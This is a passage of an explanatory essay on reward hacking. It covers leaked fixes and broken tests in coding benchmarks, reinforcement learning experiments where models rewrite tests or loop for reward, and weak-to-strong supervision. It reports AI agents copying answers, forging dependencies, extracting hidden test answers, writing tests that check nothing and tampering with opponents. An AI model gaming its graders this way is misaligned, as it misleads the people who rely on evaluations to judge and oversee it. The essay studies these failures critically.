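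Dan and colleagues measured how much such a leak can matter. On SWE-Bench Pro, a leading model copied the developers' solution word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time, so chance may explain some of the 114 failures, but probably few. In a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

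The 237 tasks are especially informative because the model copied the answer even though it could apparently have earned the same score by doing the work. Copying took fewer steps, so it was computationally simpler, but nobody measured what in the model's training produced the habit. It may have come from imitating people, since a programmer at work would often be right to look for an existing fix.

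It is therefore hard to decide which actions count as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), another engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out the action and its commands make the purpose clear, such as when it edits the program that collects the results. Its auditors allow agents to reuse public code. They never require an agent's written reasoning as proof, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

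When Dan and colleagues cut off the network, agents could not download a fix. Some instead altered the stored copies of outside software that the project depended on, or supplied a forged version of it. The tests ran in the same environment that the agent had used, so this tampering could affect the grade without appearing in the submitted code. Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there.

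This fits the concern that blocking easy exploits makes more elaborate ones worthwhile. Forging software takes more skill than copying an answer, and it manipulates the grading. But the grader is a fixed program, so the agents didn't have to model a person's beliefs or blind spots.

### Remembered answers and broken tests

An agent that read a project during pretraining may not need to look anything up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened for quality. GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to find out what they remembered. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when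 given only the task's identifier. Because GPT-5 could see the fix while it asked, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

The audit also found a reason memory helps. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One set of hidden tests requires a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, while one that remembers the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required.

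OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. On those tasks, a model that works out a solution can score worse than one that remembers the answer.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after another audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on that audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

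Dan and colleagues then had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. Of the 731 tasks, they repaired 391 and discarded 89. Even so, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong solutions that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. One was a program that was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked up the 16 queries in the tests. AI models judged the solutions to be wrong, and an agent that couldn't see the tests would have trouble writing such a lookup table. The same audit found a problem in only 2 of 62 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1, so such a high rate isn't inevitable.

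### Eleven hours or 270

How researchers treat cheating can change a result more than any difference between models. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

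METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

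METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because too few of the long tasks remained. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work. That assumption would have been wrong for about two thirds of the copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. The most informative remedy is probably to close the leak and rerun the task, as Dan and colleagues did. Even then, the rate of cheating may not be a stable property of a model. METR believes it also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

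### From evaluation to training

The KDD Cup models learned from data that included the patient numbers. A leak that exists only in a test does not change the model being tested, because an agent's parameters stay the same when it copies a fix during an evaluation. Such a leak affects later models only if someone uses the results to select or train them.

People often select models by benchmark score. Companies publish scores when they release models, and Dan and colleagues note that practitioners use SWE-Bench Pro scores to choose between them. If a developer tests eight versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, a leak in the benchmark may favor the version most likely to use it. But choosing one version out of eight conveys only three bits of information, so its influence is weak compared with that of training, which adjusts the model's parameters repeatedly.

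The same kinds of task are used in benchmarks and in training, where a model can be rewarded directly for exploiting a leak. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B, on copies of projects that still contained the later fixes. The developers counted commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's full history, and concluded that models tend to earn rewards by looking at the fixes. If every copy contains its own fix, adding more such tasks does nothing to discourage this. The developers removed the later fixes from their own training tasks and report that their finished model doesn't exploit them.

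Leaks and weak tests can also affect models that learn by imitation, since these models learn from wrong solutions as well as correct ones. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks and recorded solutions for training coding agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* confirmed 324 wrong fixes (6.5%) among 5,016 recordings used to train one such agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The audit produced verified new tests for 290 of the wrong fixes, but not for the other 34.

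## Reinforcement learning experiments with exploitable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a coding model never tries looking up a leaked fix during training, training can't reinforce that exploit, however simple it is and however much reward it would earn. Supervised learning doesn't require the model to try a rule first. A classifier trained on Waterbirds gets the correct label with every image, and each label favors any rule that would have predicted it, even one the network has never followed.

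Several of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training weights attempt i by its advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

where r_i is the attempt's reward. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem, and each attempt earns 3.5 points if it passes the tests and 0.5 if it fails. If the only attempt that passes is an exploit, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight honest solutions pass as well, the exploit's advantage is only about 0.9, and so is that of each honest solution. The exploit is equally simple in both cases, but training pushes toward it four times as hard when honest solutions are missing.

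Whether the model ever tries the exploit depends on how likely it is to do so on each attempt and on the length of training. A run of 200 steps with 256 attempts each gives 51,200 attempts. A model that tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts will try it about five times during the run, while one that tries it once in a million attempts has only about a 5% chance of trying it at all. Exploits that need many unusual actions in a row are therefore less likely to be tried, even if the network has no preference for simple functions. But a complicated action may still be common if people often do it in the pretraining text.

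### Boats that go in circles

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. The reward was flawed in this case, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent still ran past the coin. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments where the reward is reasonable but a bug or a missing restriction lets the agent avoid the task, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

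AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) is a set of small puzzles, each with an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a simplified boat race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns reward when it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can also earn reward without completing laps, by stepping off an arrow tile and back onto it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and used them to train four language models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

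All four models learned to step back and forth. In the two largest, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no such gap between them, so training must have produced it.

The smaller models seem to have learned the exploit, stepping back and forth, because it was easier to find than completing laps, not because it earned more reward. Çağatan and Zhao report that these models never sampled the lap-completing strategy, so training could not reinforce it. A model that heads for the nearest reward finds the back-and-forth loop almost at once, but a lap takes a long series of correct moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that the researchers tested without training it on the puzzle, completed laps and got an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. If the training episodes were about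 as long, laps would have earned at least as much observed reward as stepping back and forth.

More exploration doesn't always help. In another puzzle, the shortest path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Prompting the model to explore made it try more routes at first, but it still settled on the short path once it came across it unpunished. Giving the model a longer memory of its own moves didn't help either. Across the puzzles, a small bonus for randomness mostly left the behavior unchanged, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

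Models can also settle too early on a poor strategy when the reward is right. In a puzzle about reaching a goal on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for each further step. This scored better than wandering without finding the goal, but far worse than reaching it. In one of its training runs, the largest model found the goal.

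The boat race has a weakness as a test of reward hacking, because the prompts never mentioned laps. A model that collects reward without knowing what else it was supposed to do isn't clearly misbehaving. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training. Some of the failure happened because the model didn't know the task, but 22 was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

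### Coding models that can rewrite their tests

The models in the boat race kept the first strategy that earned reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed models reaching an exploit less directly. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompts never suggested it. In practice, a developer would deny this access, but Wu and Tang allowed it because rewritten tests are easy to detect.

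Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still made real checks, and the models' programs failed them. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. After training, Phi exploited its access on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%.

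Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may have just been following a common programming habit. Programmers often write tests along with their code, and the models may have learned to do the same in pretraining. That would explain why the early tests made real checks. If so, the models were already writing the test function often, and training could then strengthen whichever versions happened to pass. They wouldn't have had to search for the exploit, because it was a small variation on something they already did.

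Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to rewriting because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When given easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama solved fewer and did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could affect each training step, to between 10 and 50 of the 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models took up the exploit.

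The limit is especially informative because it changed neither the problems nor the exploit, so their relative simplicity was the same in every run. The timing of the exploit's takeover still depended on how much honest success was reinforced. The limit may have worked partly by slowing the models' progress on honest solutions, but that would not have made the exploit simpler.

Learning the exploit also left the Phi model less able to solve problems honestly. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of new problems, compared with 15.2% for a version that never had access during training. This resembles gradient starvation, because once every attempt in a group passes by the same exploit, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model stops learning to program.

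Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as taking a shortcut or deceiving someone. They averaged the differences between the models' internal signals for the paired sentences to get a direction for each idea, then measured how far the signals during programming pointed in each direction. Scores on the shortcut direction rose along with the exploit and separated exploiting attempts from others with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for irrelevant qualities, such as formality, had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Deception scores rose only modestly and overlapped considerably between exploiting and other attempts.

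Wu and Tang take this as a sign that the models represent the exploit as opportunism more than as deliberate deception. That fits the behavior, since using a test that checks nothing doesn't require representing anyone's beliefs. The result doesn't show that the models chose the exploit because it was easy. The sentences used to derive the shortcut direction describe raising a score without achieving its purpose, such as closing customer complaints without fixing the problem. The direction therefore measures something like gaming a metric, which can be easy or hard. When the researchers reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on this direction during training, Phi's exploit rate fell to 24.9% and its honest success rate recovered to 12.0%.

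### Rates across finished models

Those models were small, and the researchers had given them an unusual opportunity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could use exploits that common test setups leave open. For example, answers might be stored beside the input files, or a checker might not verify that the agent had done every step. Thaman counted an exploit whenever the records showed one, even if the final answer was right.

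Each task also had a hard version with larger inputs, tighter limits and additional checks, which took more work to solve honestly but left the exploits unchanged. The table gives the exploit rates of seven of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
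| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), a gap too large to be chance. But R1-Zero's lack of training on examples may explain some of the gap, since that training may discourage exploits. The two Claude models, whose developers combined reinforcement learning with other training, had the lowest rates. The comparison shows that training after pretraining matters a great deal, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman also describes it as observational.

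The more detailed figures call for some caution. The stated sample gives fewer than 100 scored runs per model for each of the four kinds of task, so a single exploit should amount to more than 1%. But the paper lists rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3, which can't be simple proportions.

All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often than the standard ones. A successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls (commands or programs the agent runs) on hard tasks and 12 on standard ones. The agents also used more exploits when they had to complete several steps in sequence. The exploit rate rose sharply at five steps, the first length to include a step whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. In both comparisons, honest work took more effort and was less certain to succeed, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

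### Whether the exploits were simpler than the task

Many explanations of reward hacking assume that exploits are easier than doing the task honestly. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that training pushes models toward an evaluator's blind spots because getting high reward takes less computation there, but they don't measure this. The experiments in this section support the hypothesis for some exploits and some meanings of "simple".

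Many of these exploits were simpler than the task, if simpler means taking fewer steps. In one of Thaman's log-searching tasks, honest work takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied it in two. Where models' reasoning was visible, it included an explicit reason for 72% of the exploits, often that the exploit was more efficient. Written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an action, so the number of tool calls is better evidence.

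In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning a model needs to exploit a loophole. They trained language models on math problems with a planted loophole. In some runs the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and in others the checker accepted a class of wrong answers. The researchers then cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. Their score is the area under E(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, where E(t) is the expected reward after a fraction t of the reasoning. The score is near 1 for a model that can earn the reward from the start, and near 0 for one that needs almost all of its reasoning.

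The score rose sharply when models began to use the loophole and stayed low in models trained without one. The length of the written reasoning, however, changed in much the same way in both groups. The exploiting models still wrote long, plausible solutions but no longer needed them to earn the reward, so the exploit required much less computation than the models used. Because the researchers designed the loopholes to be easy to use, this result is weak evidence about how much computation exploits require in general.

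Using leaked answers was also a simple solution, if "simple" means that training reaches it quickly. In a preliminary study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same problems and a similar loophole. With ordinary training, the average reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. On problems without leaked answers, the model's average peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two.

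But learning speed is a worse measure of simplicity in reinforcement learning than it was for Marty and colleagues' digits and watermarks, because it also depends on how often the model tries a solution and how much more reward that solution earns than the alternatives. Wu and Tang's limit on honest reward made the models adopt the same exploit sooner, even though the exploit had not become simpler.

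None of these experiments measured description length in bits. A model can reuse the same empty test for every programming problem, whereas each problem needs a different honest program, so the exploit plausibly has a much shorter description. Repeating a number from the prompt is plausibly also much shorter to describe than solving a math problem. In the boat race, there is no obvious difference in length between the exploit and the intended behavior. "Step on and off this tile" is about as short as "keep going clockwise", and both take one move per turn. The exploit there was mainly easier to find.

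Some indirect evidence suggests that exploits are not simple. Deng and colleagues cite work that connects reward hacking with sharp minima, which are parameter settings where small changes quickly worsen a network's performance. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' account, simple functions occupy large regions of the parameter space, so a simple exploit should survive small changes to the parameters. But two training methods that discourage sharp minima only slightly delayed the exploit in Deng and colleagues' runs. The indirect evidence is too weak to outweigh the more direct reasons for thinking that the programming and math exploits had short descriptions.

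### Elaborate exploits and exploits left unused

Some exploits took considerable work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had already trained models play text games with access to files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. In the most difficult setup, the researchers encrypted the solution and put the key in a separate folder among many irrelevant files. In at least one series of word-guessing games, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a decrypted file and then set out to do the same in the next game.

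The model took many steps to find a five-letter word, but the prompt asked it to win in few turns, and file operations didn't count as turns. An exploit can therefore take many steps without reducing the reward. On a far larger scale, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

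A long search may also be worthwhile if its result is easy to reuse. Roth and colleagues had three models play series of ten games, with each model remembering its earlier games. The models often played several games before they found the hidden solution, then almost always used it again. This was not training, because the models' parameters didn't change, but training could have a similar effect. If one attempt in thousands finds a complicated exploit, the reward strengthens the whole sequence of actions, and later attempts no longer have to search for it.

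Many models also left easy exploits unused. In Thaman's standard runs, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Every model had the same opportunities, so the exploits alone can't explain this difference. When Thaman closed most of the loopholes, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful work hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Exploits were therefore seldom the only way a model could succeed.

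A model may leave an exploit unused because it never notices it, because honest work is easy enough, or because its training discourages exploits. Overall exploit rates don't show which explanation is right, but individual runs sometimes do. In one of Roth and colleagues' games, Gemini found a bug and rejected it because using it would break the rules, then kept looking for the stored answer. Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the exploit rate in all five models they tested, though not to zero.

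Some of these games had an opponent, and the model could read the opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. On average, the 12 models read the instructions 17.5% of the time and inserted text 3.8% of the time. Seven models never inserted text, while Gemini did in 31.4% of its series. The two files were in the same folder, so the difference probably isn't entirely due to inserting text being harder. Inserting text is the closest any of these experiments comes to an extreme exploit, but it targeted another player, not the evaluator.

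### Varying the difficulty of task and exploit

To find out how much ease matters, researchers could train models on every combination of several task difficulties and several exploit difficulties, with equal rewards for the task and the exploit. If ease decides the outcome, models should switch from the exploit to honest work roughly where the exploit becomes harder than the task. If the outcome depends on whether models discover the exploit, showing it to them at the start of training should remove most of the effect of hiding it well. Researchers would also have to vary the amount of honest reward separately, as Wu and Tang did, because harder tasks produce fewer successes as well as requiring more work.

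Roth and colleagues ran parts of this experiment. They made their games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing two guesses at a word instead of six, and the exploit rate rose in most games and models. In a separate test, they made the solution progressively harder to find, and the rate fell. Two of the five models used the solution every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. For those two, finding the exploit seems to have mattered more than the effort of using it, since reading the file took no more work once they knew where it was. But the study did not combine the two kinds of difficulty, and it tested models that were already trained, so its results don't show what training would reinforce.

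Wang, Joshi and colleagues varied the difficulty of an exploit during training. They put a calculation that gave the answer in the prompt, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, instead of the answer itself. The calculations had up to three steps. Each additional step slowed the model's learning, but in every condition it eventually earned nearly the full reward. This is a narrow test, because a short calculation is still much easier than most math problems, and the experiment never made the exploit harder than solving the problem honestly.

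None of these studies varied the difficulty of the intended task and the difficulty of the exploit together during training. This would be easy to do in the boat race, because researchers could lengthen the lap or the exploit loop one tile at a time and count how often an untrained model completes each by chance.

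## Experiments with evaluators who make mistakes

Most of the exploits in the games and coding tasks took advantage of a program that awarded points. When people give the ratings, a model can exploit flaws in their judgment instead. Item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's list *AGI Ruin* describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, including undeserved high scores.

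Yudkowsky adds that an AI would kill its raters if it perfectly learned what they reward and perfectly maximized it. Small experiments can't settle this, because it depends on how powerful the AI is and how hard it searches for high ratings. The claim about prediction is easier to test.

### Which errors a learner keeps

The description-length calculation implies that a learner with a simplicity prior should learn its evaluator's systematic errors, because a short rule can predict them. It should ignore the idiosyncratic errors, because it would have to memorize them one by one.

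Whether an error is idiosyncratic or systematic also depends on what information the learner has and how capable it is. Suppose a program learns to predict a teacher's marks for thousands of essays, and the teacher occasionally makes a mistake when adding up the points. If she makes more of these mistakes late at night and each essay is labelled with the time she marked it, a capable program can notice the pattern and predict some of them, while a weaker program may treat them as random.

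### Wrong labels that outnumber the right ones

Neural networks tolerate random label errors well. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept the correctly labeled images in a training set and added images with labels chosen at random. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network still classified 91% of new MNIST digits correctly. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 10.9% of all the labels were correct, compared with 10% if every label had been random.

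The results were similar on harder images. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to averaging across training examples. Random labels push the network in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push it the same way. To check this, they replaced the random labels with a formula for their average effect, as if every training step used unlimited examples. Accuracy then no longer fell as they increased the noise.

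With real training steps the cancellation is incomplete, so noise increases the amount of data a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

The researchers also made one wrong label for each digit especially common, for example the digit that a network most easily confused with the right one. There were 20 noisy labels for every correct one. The network did about as well as with uniform noise as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any single wrong label. When the favored wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, by one reader's estimate from the published graph.

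Zack M. Davis uses this result in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects powerful AI to kill everyone. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings would cause death rather than a small loss of performance. She admits that experiments with digits may not apply to future AI.

One commenter answered that the experiment fits Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose 30% of the pictures of the digit 1 are labeled "7" and the rest are labeled "1". A network that learns to predict labels will give "7" a probability of about 30% and "1" about 70%. Its top answer is still "1", so it is scored as fully accurate even though it has learned the labelers' error. If the two labels were equally common, it would be right about half the time, and if "7" were more common, it would almost always be wrong.

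An opponent replied that mislabeling a digit a fixed share of the time is also an error with a short description. If such errors did as much harm as Yudkowsky suggests, accuracy should have fallen as they became more common, but it hardly changed until the highest error rates. Another participant pointed out that the top answer should stay correct at every noise level below a tie, yet accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as noise increased. Errors that didn't fully cancel out could explain that decline, since accuracy held steady when Rolnick and colleagues simulated unlimited examples.

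The commenter's explanation seems right about this experiment, but the experiment leaves out the most important case, which is systematic error. The chance of a wrong label depended at most on which digit an image showed. Real labelers often misjudge particular kinds of images. If they always read a 7 with a bar through it as a 4, the most common label for those images is wrong, and hiring more of the same labelers won't help. Rolnick and colleagues' results are strong evidence that networks discard idiosyncratic errors, but they provide little evidence about what networks do when systematic errors make the wrong answer the most common one.

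### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied errors that do depend on the input. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, trained the same large model on correct labels.

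They measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

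The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

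The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest of the three to how companies train assistants, so the poor result deserves extra weight.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do better than its labels because the large model has already learned the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. A concept the model already has takes few bits to describe, while the small supervisor's particular errors may take more. The students' internal signals fit this explanation. Linear classifiers trained on these signals with correct labels had an average accuracy of 72% for the original model and 78% after the model had learned from the supervisor's flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.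 Learning from flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's signals, even where its own answers were wrong.

The students also learned some of the supervisor's errors. When there are only two possible answers, a student that is always right agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. The students often agreed with the supervisor more often than that, so they must have shared some of its mistakes.

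Training for longer could make this worse. On the ChatGPT task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. It hadn't seen any example twice, so it can't simply have been memorizing individual mistakes and was probably learning patterns in them. This resembles the description-length account, in which a learner first adopts a fairly simple intended solution and later adds a more complicated rule that fits the labels better.

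The researchers could stop this decline by using correct labels to choose when to end training. That raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language questions. Someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't have those labels.

A more practical method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method helped less, or did harm, on some tasks and when the two models were similar in size. It also relies on the student's first inclinations being mostly right, because it would make a confidently wrong student harder to correct.

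### How much of the error the students copied

In the discussion of Davis's dialogue, the commenter who defended Yudkowsky used the paper's graphs to estimate how much copying the supervisor's mistakes had hurt the students. He assumed that the supervisor answered 60% of the language questions correctly. When the supervisor was right, the student agreed about 90% of the time, so it made errors it had not copied on 6% of all questions. When the supervisor was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, or on another 28% of all questions. By this estimate, copying accounts for 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error.

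A critic objected that this counts every shared mistake as a copied one. Some questions are hard for any model, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes even if both learned from correct labels. When the supervisor and the student were about the same size, they gave very similar answers, but the student would probably have given those answers with any supervisor.

The ceiling provides a rough correction. In the commenter's example, the student gets 66% right, 6 points more than its supervisor. If those 6 points are about a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, as was typical for the largest students of the smallest supervisors, the ceiling is 84%. The student would have been wrong on 16% of the questions even with correct labels, so the supervisor's labels would account for about 18 of the 34 points it lost. This calculation combines estimates for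 models of different sizes, so the exact number doesn't mean much. But the result suggests that copying was a large part of the problem and that the original estimate was too high.

The other side also pointed out that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes. This is surprising if more capable learners should predict their teachers better, since the larger students had more than enough capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues conclude that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited training data.

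That result is evidence against the idea that greater capability always brings more copying, but it is weaker evidence about human supervisors. During pretraining, the large models learned a great deal about how people think and write, but nothing specifically about how small models go wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore find human errors easier to imitate, which would make these results too optimistic.

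They also had the opposite worry, that the students did well only because they had seen people answer similar questions during pretraining. To test this, they used image models pretrained without labels. AlexNet, which had 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, labeled images to train a classifier built on one of these models. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen the task done in pretraining.

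### Errors that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues then controlled how predictable the supervisor's errors were. They recorded a language model's internal signals on a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on those signals. The supervisor classifiers could use only some of the signals, while the student classifier could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the signals the supervisor lacked.

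In this setup, students did little better than their supervisors and copied many of their mistakes. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random, so that the full set was exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

The most informative test combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added, so it avoided the random errors but reproduced most of the systematic ones.

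This is the clearest confirmation of the argument about predictable errors, but it provides little evidence about the simplicity bias of deep networks. The student was a linear classifier with a mild penalty on large weights. Many ordinary statistical methods would have behaved the same way, because learning an error that appears consistently in the data doesn't require a special preference for simplicity.

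Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of errors on the language tasks. They gave each set of labels the same accuracy but placed the wrong labels on different questions, such as random ones, the longest ones or the ones the large model was least confident about. The results varied widely. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict what its student will learn.

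In the most extreme version, each question included a sentence with the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The label always agreed with that opinion, so a student could predict its supervisor perfectly by reading one word. On average, the student recovered 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Rewarding confidence raised the average to only 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original questions, and the results varied a lot between tasks.

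Here the rule that fits the training labels best is also very easy to find, so it isn't surprising that the students learned it. Predicting a human rater is probably between learning this rule and predicting a small model's errors in difficulty. Burns and colleagues propose testing whether their results hold when the supervisors are people, such as third-grade children supervising the strongest current models. That would be closer to the real problem than changing labels by a formula, because children's mistakes follow patterns that a model may have learned in pretraining but that nobody has written into the prompt.

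### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A very capable model could in principle learn to predict everything its raters would say. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about its accounts, and auditors decide which answers are right. An embezzler forges an invoice well enough to fool the auditors, but the model has detected that the supplier doesn't exist. If someone asks whether the payment was legitimate, the model can answer no, which is correct, or yes, which is what the auditors would believe.

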